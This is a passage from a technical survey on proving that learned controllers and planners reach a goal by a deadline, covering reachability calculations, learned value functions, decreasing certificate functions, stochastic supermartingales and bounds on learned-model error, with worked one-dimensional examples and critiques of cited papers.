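The controller is fixed, so e is another unknown, and the recursion can take the minimum over both e and w. RoVer-CoRe uses this substitution to prove that a system avoids collisions, but it also works for arrival. In the one-dimensional example, the planner still arrives within five steps from every starting point in [4, 5] as long as e is at most 0.4. Far from the goal, it applies a full unit even if its estimate is slightly wrong. With an error of 0.5, a run can miss the deadline by going 5, 4.1, 3.2, 2.3, 1.4 and then 0.6, because at 1.4 the planner estimates its position as 0.9 and brakes too early.

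For simple controllers, the worst error has an exact formula. For a neural network, RoVer-CoRe first uses a network verifier to bound the actions the controller might take at each state, then assumes the worst action within those bounds. This is sound but more conservative.

In one test, an aircraft follows a runway's centerline at 5 m/s, using a network that estimates its position from images. On a grid of about a million points, each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a GPU. The calculations showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stayed within bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors in a test set. If the other 0.32% occurred independently and the network processed ten images a second, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. Such a run might still be safe, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

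The other test uses a rover with an MPC planner and a network that imitates it. Lin and colleagues stored the planner's actions on a grid so they could verify them directly, without the network. Bounding the network's actions at 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes, and computing the values took another 20 seconds. The set of starts that might lead to a collision was larger for the network than for the planner, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its actions are loose. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs of the planner from each grid point with random estimation errors, but the simulations missed many unsafe starts that the calculation found.

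In a simpler version of the rover problem, the verification tool NNV produced unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while RoVer-CoRe took 27 seconds on a GPU. The gap might be smaller with a faster tool such as CORA. All these problems have only three state variables, and grids work best on problems this small.

### Learning the value function, then checking it

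For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for a drone that must overtake another and fly through a gate. The two drones together have twelve state variables, and the other drone's acceleration is uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s².

Their value function has no deadline, so the usual recursion can have several solutions, some with the wrong sign. Multiplying the margins at step t by γ^t, with γ below 1, gives the recursion a single solution. Late arrivals then have smaller values, but still positive ones. If γ is small enough, the value function is also *Lipschitz continuous* (its slope is bounded), which makes it easier to learn. But if γ is too small, late arrivals have values so close to zero that numerical error can change their sign. They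 use 0.95, which still leaves 21% of the margin after 30 steps.

The learned function is not a proof. When the drone started from states with positive learned values, it succeeded in only 89% of simulated runs, even though the disturbances were random instead of worst-case. Li and colleagues therefore certify small balls of starting states after training:

1. They simulate the learned controller from the center of the ball without disturbances, and record its actions.
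2. They bound how far any other run that uses the same actions can be from this one. If the ball has radius ρ, each disturbance is at most ε, and L and M limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the disturbance, the distance after t steps is at most L^t ρ + Mε(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)).
3. If the simulated run is inside the goal by more than this distance allows for at some step t ≤ T, every run from the ball arrives by then. The same check at earlier steps rules out collisions.

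The bound can grow quickly. If L were 1.1, a radius of 0.1 would become 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.74 after 30, compared with the gate's radius of 0.3 meters. A slower method based on second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimization, finds the worst margin more precisely. Both run ten times a second.

Every simulated run that started from a state certified by this slower method succeeded, as did all 50 hardware flights included in the results. Li and colleagues excluded a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries and motion-tracking failures, which the disturbance bound does not cover.

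The certificate applies to the recorded actions played back in order, so it proves that the task is possible from the ball, but not that the learned controller succeeds when it reacts to the states that occur. Each check takes little computation, but covering a region takes a lot because it requires many balls. In twelve dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 700 billion balls of radius 0.1.

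Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, accept a probabilistic guarantee to get larger certified regions. They simulate 158 pairs of nearby starts and use the largest separation at each step as that step's limit, in place of the formula above. With 99.9% confidence, a new pair exceeds the limit for a given step with probability at most 10%. But ruling out collisions requires the limits to hold at every step until arrival, and their proof treats each step separately. The same sample-size formula requires about 740 pairs to cover 30 limits jointly.

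While the drone flies, Smith and colleagues enlarge the certified region near its current position by sampling 158 starting states from a ball, shrinking the ball to exclude any that fail, and repeating until none do. If the drone is in neither region, a planner that samples action sequences steers it back towards one. They note that the probabilities apply to states drawn by their sampling method, which may differ from the states the drone encounters in flight. The full calculation is also too slow, taking 126 milliseconds per step on average when the drone needs a new action every 100 milliseconds.

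The learned function itself can serve as a proof if its errors all point the same way. *ConDR* (2026) explains that errors that raise the value are the dangerous ones, because they make unsafe states look safe. For arrival, they make states that miss the deadline look as if they meet it. Suppose a learned sequence W0, W1, …, WT satisfies W0(x) ≤ ℓ(x) and

**W(k+1)(x) ≤ max{ ℓ(x), min over w of W(k)(f(x, π(x), w)) }**

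at every state. Then each Wk is at most the true value Vk, so a positive WT(x) proves arrival by the deadline, however inaccurate W is otherwise.

A verifier can search for states that violate these inequalities, and training can then correct the violations. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such counterexamples to train value functions for safety. That method represents the closed-loop dynamics with a neural network fitted to sampled data, so the proof also has to account for the difference between that network and the real system.

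## Certificate functions that bound the arrival time

A single function of the state can prove that the system reaches its goal, without computing reachable sets. The function must decrease at every step until the system arrives, and its rate of decrease bounds the arrival time.

### A function that falls until the system arrives

Suppose that for some function V and some numbers m and δ > 0:

- V(x) > m at every state outside G
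- V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ V(x) − δ at every state x outside G, for every allowed disturbance w.

If a run has not arrived by step k, V has fallen k times and is at most V(x(0)) − kδ. But V still exceeds m, because the state is outside G. Both can be true only while kδ < V(x(0)) − m, so the run arrives within

**(V(x(0)) − m)/δ steps, rounded up.**

If this number is at most T for every starting state in X0, the controller meets the deadline. The second condition only has to hold at states where V is no larger than its maximum over X0, because V can't rise above that maximum before arrival.

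The check involves one step of the closed loop, so it needs only one copy of the planner however late the deadline is, unlike Chang and colleagues' formula. Richards and How's proof for variable-horizon MPC has the same form, with the cost of the best plan as V.

In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.1, an obvious choice is V = |x|, with m = 0.5. While |x| is at least 1, V falls by at least 0.9 per step. When |x| is between 0.5 and 1, the next state is within 0.1 of zero, so V may fall by only 0.4 from just outside the goal. A single rate that holds for all states can therefore be at most 0.4, which gives a bound of 4.5/0.4 = 11.25, or 12 steps, compared with the true answer of 5.

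Many certificates require V to fall by a percentage at each step instead of a fixed amount. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* uses the condition V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). In the example, this holds outside the goal with κ = 0.18. The worst case is x = 5, where V may fall only from 5 to 4.1. Since 5 × 0.82^k first drops below 0.5 at k = 12, this bound is also 12 steps.

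### Recovering the true deadline

The bound is loose because V = |x| falls so little on the last step. The conditions put no limit on V inside the goal, so a designer can lower it there:

- V(x) = |x| outside G
- V(x) = 2.25|x| − 0.625 inside G.

The two pieces meet at |x| = 0.5. A run that lands within 0.1 of zero now has V ≤ −0.4, so every step from outside the goal lowers V by at least 0.9. The bound becomes 4.5/0.9 = 5 steps, which is exact.

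Another solution is to let V depend on time, as in V(x, k) = |x| − (5 − 0.9k). This function is at most zero for every start in [4, 5], and until the state arrives, if V is at most zero at one step, it is also at most zero at the next. At step 5, V equals |x| − 0.5, so the state must be in the goal. The states where V is at most zero form an interval that shrinks from [−5, 5] at step 0 to [−0.5, 0.5] at step 5, through the same must-reach sets that the backward calculation found.

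If every run from X0 arrives by T, a suitable V exists. For example, V(x) can be the largest number of steps that any run from x can take before it arrives, which falls by at least 1 at every step. If the search for V fails even though the property holds, either the search covered too few functions or the verifier's bounds were too loose.

In continuous time, the tutorial gives conditions under which every run that starts where V ≤ c2 enters the smaller region V ≤ c1 in finite time. While V is between c1 and c2, it must fall at a rate of at least κV, and the run must stay inside the box where the verifier checks this. This rate implies that entry takes at most ln(c2/c1)/κ, though the theorem itself gives no time bound. If c2 is 100 times c1 and κ is 0.5 per second, the limit is about 9.2 seconds.

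### Adding a barrier

V sometimes rules out collisions too. In the example, V = |x| never exceeds 5 before arrival, so no run enters a forbidden region beyond 5.2. But V can't rule out a run entering a forbidden region at [−3, −2], because V is smaller there than at the start.

A second function B, called a *barrier*, can do this. B must be at most zero on the start set and positive on the forbidden set. From any state outside G where B ≤ 0, every possible next state must also have B ≤ 0. Here B(x) = −x − 0.5 works because it is at most zero when x ≥ −0.5, and from any such state outside the goal the next state is −0.1 or higher. With such a B, V has to fall only at states where B ≤ 0, which can make V easier to find.

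### Random dynamics: "eventually" and "by T"

If disturbances are random and occasionally large, V may rise on some runs no matter how good the controller is. The certificate then has to limit V's *expected* next value. The expectation can also cover random numbers that the planner draws, as long as they are independent and identically distributed across steps, so the approach can in principle be used for planners that search at random.

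Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, describe two such functions. Both assume that the system can't leave some known set. An *additive reach-avoid supermartingale* V satisfies these conditions, for a required probability p:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere, and V ≤ 1 on the start set.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is at least δ lower than the present value.

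A supermartingale is a random quantity that doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less ever reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. So the run stays safe with probability at least p. The run also can't stay outside the target forever, because V would have to keep falling on average without going below zero.

The *multiplicative* version requires the expected next value of V to be at most γV for some γ below 1, and V to be at least some m > 0 outside the target. Each version can be converted into the other.

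Both theorems conclude that the system arrives *eventually* with probability p, and a short argument extends them to a deadline. Until a run arrives or V reaches 1/(1 − p), the sum V + δk doesn't rise on average, and it starts at 1 or less. If the run is still going at step N, the sum is at least δN. The probability that a run has become unsafe or has not arrived by step N is therefore at most the larger of 1 − p and 1/(δN). For the multiplicative version, γ^N/m replaces 1/(δN).

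The choice of version strongly affects the deadline. Suppose the one-dimensional system has no disturbance, but each action has a 20% chance of doing nothing. A run from 5 needs five successful actions. It eventually arrives with probability 1, but the probability that it arrives by step 5 is only 0.33. Let n be the number of successes still needed.

| Method | Deadline for at least 90% of runs |
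|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 8 steps |
| Multiplicative, V = 4^(n−5) | 9 steps |
| Additive, V = n/5 | 63 steps |

Other certificates aim at a deadline from the start. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) bounds the probability of reaching a target within a fixed number of steps while staying safe on the way. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a formula for the probability of leaving a region within N steps. If the region is everything outside G, leaving it means arriving. The method needs a function v and numbers α ≥ 0 and β such that:

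- v ≤ 0 outside G and v ≤ 1 inside it
- the expected next value of v is at least αv + β outside G
- α^N v + β(1 + α + … + α^(N−1)) ≤ 1 inside G.

The probability of arriving within N steps is then at least α^N v(x(0)) + β(1 + α + … + α^(N−1)). For the earlier process that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step, v can be 0 outside the goal and 1 inside, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. For five steps, the bound equals the true probability, about 0.41.

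### Which conditions worked

Cao and colleagues tested the supermartingales against three other conditions for eventual arrival:

- *Stay and progress* uses one function to bound the chance of ever leaving the safe set, and another that falls on average outside the target.
- *Discounted* uses a function h that is at least p on the start set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 at unsafe states. Before arrival, h(x) must be at most r times its expected next value, for some r below 1.
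- *Two-function* has the same limits on h, but h only has to avoid falling on average. A second, bounded function must rise on average by at least h at every step before arrival, so a run can't continue forever with h positive.

They used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, to search for polynomials, and repeated training to search for small neural networks. All four test systems have two state variables.

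| System and type of function | Stay and progress | Supermartingales | Discounted | Two-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Polynomial system with strong noise; polynomials | Failed at p = 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65 | Not tried | Found | Found |
| 2. Predator and prey; polynomials | Failed at 0.60, found at 0.85 and 0.90 | Not tried | Found | Found |
| 3. Stable linear system; polynomials | Found at 0.80 | Not tried | Found | Found |
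| 3. Same system; networks with two layers of 4 neurons | Failed at 0.6 and 0.8 | Found at 0.6, failed at 0.8 | Found | Found |
| 3. Same system; networks with two layers of 8 neurons | Failed at 0.6 and 0.8 | Found at both | Found | Found |
| 4. Nonlinear feedback control; networks | Failed at 0.4 and 0.6 | Not tried | Found | Found |

The "stay and progress" condition often fails because it requires a positive chance of staying safe forever, while the task requires safety only until arrival. Surprisingly, it succeeded at the higher probabilities on the second system, but those tests allowed polynomials of higher degree. The supermartingales did not apply to three of the systems because these certificates require a set the system can't leave.

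The polynomial method took less than 18 seconds in every test. The neural network method found no certificate for the first two systems within the ten rounds of training allowed. However, it can handle the fourth system, which the polynomial method cannot because the system's equations contain a sine.

*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) helps explain why the discounted condition did well. For a single starting state, a suitable h exists whenever p is below the true probability of arrival. But that h may be too irregular for a polynomial to approximate. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) therefore looks for necessary and sufficient conditions on continuous functions, which polynomials can approximate on a bounded region.

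The discounted condition also implies a weak deadline. A run that arrives at step k in effect counts as r^k of a success, and the average over runs must be at least p. The first system used r = 0.9999. With p = 0.65, the condition gives no guarantee of arrival within the first 4,300 steps, and guarantees arrival by step 10,000 with a probability of only 0.45.

### Training a network to be the certificate

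Neural certificates usually come from a loop called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. Train V, and often the controller as well, until the conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. Use a verifier to search the whole region for a state that violates them.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, V is a certificate.

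A violating state shows only that this V is invalid. The controller may still arrive on time from there.

The α,β-CROWN verifier first searches for violations by gradient descent from many states at once. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds on the whole condition, then keeps splitting the region, into as many as tens of thousands of pieces, until the bounds are tight enough or it reaches the time limit.

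The verifier accepts only boxes, but the region where V ≤ ρ usually has curved sides. Requiring V to fall throughout a box around that region would often reject a valid certificate. The tutorial instead checks that at every state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box.

A network can satisfy the conditions and still be hard to verify. *Certified training* addresses this by using the verifier's bounds as the training loss and splitting regions where the bounds stay loose. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

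Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, apply the loop to groups of vehicles. Each vehicle i has its own function V_i and barrier. The rate of change of V_i must stay below a weighted sum of V_i and its neighbors' functions, with weights that make some positive combination of all the V_i shrink exponentially. This allows for a neighbor pushing the vehicle away from its goal, so V_i doesn't have to fall at every moment.

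The proof establishes convergence but doesn't give a deadline. If the combined function V shrinks exponentially at rate c, and every vehicle is in its goal once V falls below m, arrival takes at most ln(V(x(0))/m)/c. With c = 0.1 per second and a hundredfold fall in V, this bound is about 46 seconds. To account for error in the learned dynamics, the proof uses the largest error found on a grid of data points, but the error may be larger between those points.

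Training and verification took 37 minutes for a platoon of three vehicles and two hours for six, and did not finish for 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the three-vehicle certificate for platoons of 30 and 300. Their theorem doesn't support this as written, because it requires a map that sends each vehicle in the new platoon to a different vehicle in the verified one, which has only three. Letting several vehicles share a counterpart might repair the argument, but the condition on the weights would need rechecking for the larger platoon.

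### Proving progress by deduction

A theorem prover can prove symbolically that the same kind of function decreases, for all values of a robot's parameters at once. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. The logic distinguishes what holds after *every* run of a program from what holds after *at least one* run.

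The robot follows arcs and straight lines to waypoints. A controller may choose any acceleration that still allows the robot to meet the speed limits by the time it reaches the waypoint. The safety theorem guarantees that, in every run, the robot obeys the limits whenever it is close enough to the waypoint to count as having arrived.

The arrival theorem guarantees only that some permitted accelerations take the robot to the waypoint, provided the robot is moving forward and the waypoint is ahead. In the proof, the robot first brings its speed within the limits, then holds it constant while the function x² + y² − r² falls, where (x, y) is the waypoint's position relative to the robot and r is the tolerance. The theorem doesn't state a deadline, but a controller that follows this strategy has one if the lower speed limit is above zero. With 30 meters of path left, a speed of 1 m/s, a lower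 limit of 3 m/s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robot needs at most 1 second to speed up and another 10 to arrive. If the lower limit is zero, the robot may hold an arbitrarily low speed, so no single deadline works.

The arrival proof took 589 manual interactions, compared with 279 for safety. Engineers don't have to repeat either proof for a new controller, because software generated from the model checks each decision while the robot is driving and applies the brakes if one fails. This suits planners too complicated to analyze, but it guarantees only safety, because a planner whose decisions keep failing the check may never arrive. That guarantee no longer holds when the robot's motion departs from the model. For the best controller in simulation, this happened 4% of the time on a track with tight turns and 66% of the time on a fast one.

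Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala (2021), in *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller*, prove something about a planner's own choices. Their racing car has no map. It computes the lines that run midway between the walls it can see, and steers towards a point on them at a fixed distance ℓ ahead. They prove by hand that, near the car, these lines are the same as a full map would give if the laser scanner's range is long enough and

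D² ≥ (L + ℓ)² − m²/4,

where D is the scanner's smallest distance from any wall, L is its distance from the rear axle, and m here is the track's minimum width. The condition can be demanding. On a track 2 meters wide, with L = 0.3 and ℓ = 1, the scanner must stay at least 0.83 meters from the walls, so it can be only 17 centimeters off center. With ℓ = 0.7, the condition always holds.

Karimi and colleagues replaced the planner with a fixed set of lines and then used CORA to compute the reachable sets. On five tracks, the sets avoided the walls and, after a full lap, repeated earlier ones, which shows the car keeps completing laps. The verification took about a minute per track. CORA failed for a larger start set until they divided it, and it failed on turns of more than 90 degrees even from small start sets.

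Proofs like this rely on the reachability software being correct, including its rounding. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) instead use the KeYmaera X theorem prover to check the results. To show that one zonotope lies inside another, they use fast numerical software to find a *witness*, a matrix and a vector that express the inner set in terms of the outer one. The prover then only has to check a few linear conditions in exact arithmetic.

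In the one-dimensional example, the possible states at step 5 are 0.2 + 0.3a and the goal is 0.5b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Setting b = 0.4 + 0.6a makes the two formulas equal. Since 0.4 + 0.6 is no more than 1, b stays between −1 and 1, which proves that every run is in the goal at step 5. Hellwig and colleagues allow small rounding errors in the witness if there is a margin between the inner set and the edge of the outer set. The set at step 5 touches the edge of the goal, so it would need an exact witness.

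They use the method to prove that a system can stay in a safe set forever, not that it reaches a goal. Their two examples, a moving mass and a jet engine, have two state variables each. They checked containment for the mass by eye, although their theorem would allow a formal check. The published error bounds for the mass seem too small to include the disturbance. The bounds allow the mass's position to deviate from the formula by about a millionth of a meter per second, while the stated disturbance can move it by 0.1 meters per second.

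## Bounding a learned model's error and adding it to the guarantee

A proof about a learned model applies to the real system only once someone has bounded the difference between the two. Methods based on reachable sets, value functions and certificates all take this bound as an input. When researchers estimated the bound from data, as Gupta and Hwang did, the true error could still exceed it.

Let f be the real system and g the learned model, and suppose that

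**‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ ε**

for every state and action in some region. Each real step is then a model step plus a disturbance of size at most ε, so any method that handles bounded disturbances can use the learned model. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* takes this approach for planners whose models are neural networks.

The error bound holds only inside its region, so the proof must also show that the system stays in that region. The verifier can check this one step at a time, as it can check the planner's computing time.

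### How one-step errors grow

Suppose a controller plays back a fixed list of actions, and let d(k) be the distance between the real state and the predicted one after k steps. A model has *Lipschitz constant* L if shifting the state by some distance shifts the prediction by at most L times that distance. At each step, the existing gap grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds up to ε of new error. If the gap starts at zero, the formula that Li and colleagues used for disturbances becomes

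**d(k) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)).**

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a bound on multi-step prediction error for models that predict probability distributions. If the one-step error is at most ε = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is 0.1 for a Lipschitz constant of L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1, and 11.6 for L = 1.1.

Planning can make one-step errors larger than those measured on test data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a planner may exploit a flawed model. The optimizer selects plans with good predicted outcomes, and some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them, so the average error on held-out data is a poor substitute for ε.

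### Exchanging error for time

In the one-dimensional example, the model x + u has L = 1. Playing back five moves of −1 from x = 5 leaves the state within 5ε of zero, so the state is certain to end in the goal only if ε ≤ 0.1.

A planner that replans can use extra time to recover. In the worst case, the error opposes its motion at every step, so each full move makes only 1 − ε of progress. The run from 5 has to cover 4.5 before the deadline, which it can do if T(1 − ε) ≥ 4.5, or ε ≤ 1 − 4.5/T.

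| Deadline T | Largest ε for which arrival is provable |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.357 |
| 8 | 0.438 |
| 9 | 0.5 |

If the error bound is above 0.5, no deadline can be guaranteed, because the error can put the system outside the goal at every step, even when the planner predicts that it will land exactly on zero.

Feedback limits the error because it replaces L in the sum with a smaller number. If the closed loop multiplies every deviation by a factor c < 1 at each step, the total deviation never exceeds ε/(1 − c), however long the run lasts. The example's planner achieves c = 0 within 1 of zero, because it cancels the whole deviation in one step.

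### Deriving ε from training data

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, calculate ε as

**ε = L_err × b + e,**

where:

- e is the model's largest error at any training point in the region
- b is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point
- L_err is the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, which limits how fast the error can change between points.

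Each training point is a pair of a state and an action. At a new pair, the error is at most the error at the nearest training point plus L_err times the distance to it. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the bound is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186. Alsmeier and colleagues used a similar formula to compare a network with a planner, but they added the two functions' Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between two functions can be much smaller than that sum, because a good model rises and falls where the real system does.

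The bound applies within a region called the *trusted domain*. To build it, Knuth and colleagues discard training points where the model is unusually inaccurate, then take all pairs within a distance r of the remaining points. They increase r until it exceeds ε. A larger r can also increase b and therefore ε, so this is possible only if L_err is below 1. The planner may use a pair only if it lies within r − ε of a training point, so an error of ε in the state can't carry the system out of the domain.

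The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the start until one comes within a tolerance λ of the goal point. The controller then follows that trajectory with a one-step feedback law, which requires a model of the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. When the real system is slightly off the plan, the controller solves linear equations for the action that, according to the model, would bring the system exactly to the next planned state. The real system lands within ε of that state, and the controller repeats the correction. The error therefore stays within ε at every step instead of accumulating.

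Before accepting a plan, the planner must verify that these corrections will exist and stay within the action limits. It bounds the corrections using the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁. In the one-dimensional example, this reserves as much of the action range for corrections as Richards and How's method does.

Keeping the plan within r − ε of a training point allows for the real state to differ from the planned state by up to ε, but it doesn't account for the corrected action differing from the planned action. If the correction can be as large as c_u, the state and action together can differ from the plan by √(ε² + c_u²), so the planner should subtract that amount from r instead of ε.

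Knuth and colleagues don't set a deadline, but their proof implies a bound on arrival time. The controller makes a single plan, so it can't postpone arrival by replanning. After the plan's K steps, the real state is within ε + λ of the goal point. If G contains every state within that distance and K is at most T, the run meets the deadline. The guarantee covers one starting state, but if the feedback check also passes at the first step, the same induction covers every start within ε of that state. A finite collection of plans could therefore cover a start set.

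### Estimating the largest slope

The true L_err is the steepest slope of the error anywhere in the domain, and a finite sample may miss it. Knuth and colleagues estimate it with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. They draw many random pairs of points, compute the slope of the error between each pair, and record the steepest. They repeat this to collect many maxima. If these maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, its upper limit is L_err. They fit the distribution, test the fit, and add a margin intended to make the estimate at least as large as the true L_err with probability 0.975.

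The guarantee relies on three such estimates, one each for f − g, g₀ and g₁. If they are independent, all three are high enough with probability 0.975³, or about 0.927. Without independence, the probability is still at least 0.925. This probability is over the random samples used to compute the estimates, not over individual runs. If all three estimates are high enough, every run reaches the goal by the deadline, but if one is too low, the guarantee may fail for many runs at once.

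In simulation, the bounds held in every reported run. The table compares the planner with one that uses a learned model but ignores the trusted domain and the feedback check. For each run, the tracking error is the largest distance from the plan.

| System | Bound ε | Worst tracking error | Unconstrained planner's mean tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 0.215 | 0.199 | 8.7 |
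| Quadrotor, six state variables | 0.134 | 0.011 | 10.6 |
| Robot arm, seven joints | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.09 |
| Same arm, avoiding a table | 0.111 | 0.107 | Not reported |

The comparison gave the unconstrained planner an advantage by using the better of its results from two models, one of them trained on more data. Feedback mattered as much as the trusted domain did. On the two-variable system, executing the constrained plans without feedback gave a mean tracking error of 12.8, compared with 0.099 with feedback. Without feedback, small errors carried the system out of the trusted domain, where its trajectories diverged.

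The bound was loose for the quadrotor but nearly exact for the arm avoiding a table, so there is no general safety margin. The estimates for the first arm test used only 275 samples, although each sample has 14 dimensions. The collision check for the arm was also incomplete, because it tested only a random sample of the joint positions near the plan.

The method assumes that the real system is deterministic. With noise, two samples at the same point could have different outcomes, which would make the slope infinite. The confidence level is also exact only as the number of pairs behind each maximum goes to infinity. The system must have at least as many controls as state variables. The simulated quadrotor satisfies this because its controller sets all six linear and angular velocities directly, which a real quadrotor's four rotors can't do.

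### Fewer controls, and noise

A car can't move sideways, so it can't always return to its plan in one step. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) replaces the one-step law with *contraction*, where a feedback law makes nearby trajectories approach each other exponentially. The deviation then settles at a multiple of ε, which is 5ε if feedback removes a fifth of the deviation at each step.

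Since the tube around the plan is now wider, the size of ε matters more. The 2021 method lets the bound vary from place to place, and in its tests, applying the largest error everywhere made planning infeasible. In the one-dimensional example, a varying bound allows a shorter deadline. If the error can reach 0.3 everywhere, arrival takes up to seven steps. If it can reach 0.3 only above x = 3 and is at most 0.1 elsewhere, the worst run is 5, 4.3, 3.6, 2.9, 2.0, 1.1, 0.2, which takes six steps.

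In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) extend the approach to systems with fewer controls than degrees of freedom and with random disturbances. They learn a single bound that covers noise and model error together, again using extreme value theory to estimate the constants. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, a small real quadrotor and a wheeled robot.

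### What data alone can't establish

*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a guarantee requires some assumption about the model's error between data points. Suppose a plan passes through a small region that contains no data. Two real systems could match every observation and differ only in that region, one with an extra error of +a and the other with −a. Their next states would be 2a apart, so a reachable set that is correct for both must be at least 2a wide. The data don't limit a, so no finite width is enough.

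A sound result with a finite reachable set therefore requires some assumption about the error away from the data. Huang and colleagues' method, ForeReach, requires the user to supply a Lipschitz bound on the error from a source other than the data, such as equations with known parameter ranges. The data can't confirm this bound, but they refute it if two observed errors differ by more than the bound allows for the distance between the points where they were observed. ForeReach does not certify a plan if the data contradict the bound, or if the reachable set leaves the region where the bound applies or comes too close to an obstacle.

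The supplied bound can decide the deadline. Suppose the model in the one-dimensional example is exactly right at every whole number from −1 to 5, and its error depends only on the state. No state between those points is more than 0.5 from one of them, so ε is half the Lipschitz constant:

| Assumed Lipschitz constant of the error | ε | Provable deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
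| 1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| More than 1 | More than 0.5 | None |

ForeReach checks fixed action sequences for collisions. To prove arrival, it would need only one more check, that the reachable set lies inside G at some step up to T. But the sequences run without feedback, so the error can grow as in the open-loop formula.

Extreme value theory doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that the sampled slopes indicate how steep the unsampled ones can be. A narrow spike in the error could violate this assumption without affecting the fit. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that when some inputs are unsampled, the data support a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant but not an upper one. In high dimensions, adding samples improves the estimate slowly. The worst-case analysis in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*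 (2019) finds that halving the tolerance on the estimate takes about 2^(2n−1) times as many samples for a function of n variables. That is 8 times for two variables and 8 million times for the quadrotor's 12 states and actions. Researchers still use the extreme-value estimate, for instance in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026). It is a reasonable way to choose a bound, but a proof that depends on it is a statistical argument with an assumption that can't be checked from the data.

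### Gaussian-process error bands

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. When fitted to observed model errors, it gives a mean and a standard deviation for the error at every state and action. Together these define a band that is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. Engineers can use this band as a disturbance bound that varies with the state, without defining a trusted domain separately.

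*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) uses such a band in a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. The band is correct at any single state with probability p, but a proof of arrival needs it to be correct at every state along the run. If p = 0.95, the probability that the band is correct at all of five states fixed in advance may be as low as 0.75. The planner also chooses which states to visit, and it may select those where the model is too optimistic more often than others.

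A *uniform* bound holds everywhere in a region at once with a stated probability. According to *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019), earlier uniform bounds depended on strict assumptions. The paper derives its own from a Lipschitz constant for functions drawn from the Gaussian process, and shows that it can become arbitrarily small with enough data and computation. The assumption about behavior between data points is now in the kernel, the formula that sets how closely the values at nearby points are related. If the real error is rougher than the kernel implies, the bound can be too small. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes a bound that still holds when the kernel is somewhat wrong.

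Planning several steps ahead requires carrying the bands forward from each step to the next. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) does this with ellipsoids, enlarging them at each step to account for both the band and the error from linearizing the model. Knuth and colleagues object that such regions grow without limit over long horizons unless a suitable feedback controller is already known. The tube in their 2020 method stays at size ε, but the method can't represent noise, as a Gaussian process can.

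### Enlarging the model until it fits the recordings

Another approach starts with recordings of the real system. Engineers add uncertainty to the model's starting state, inputs and equations, and enlarge it until the model can account for everything recorded. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, do this with a linear program that keeps the reachable sets as small as possible. They distinguish three levels of agreement:

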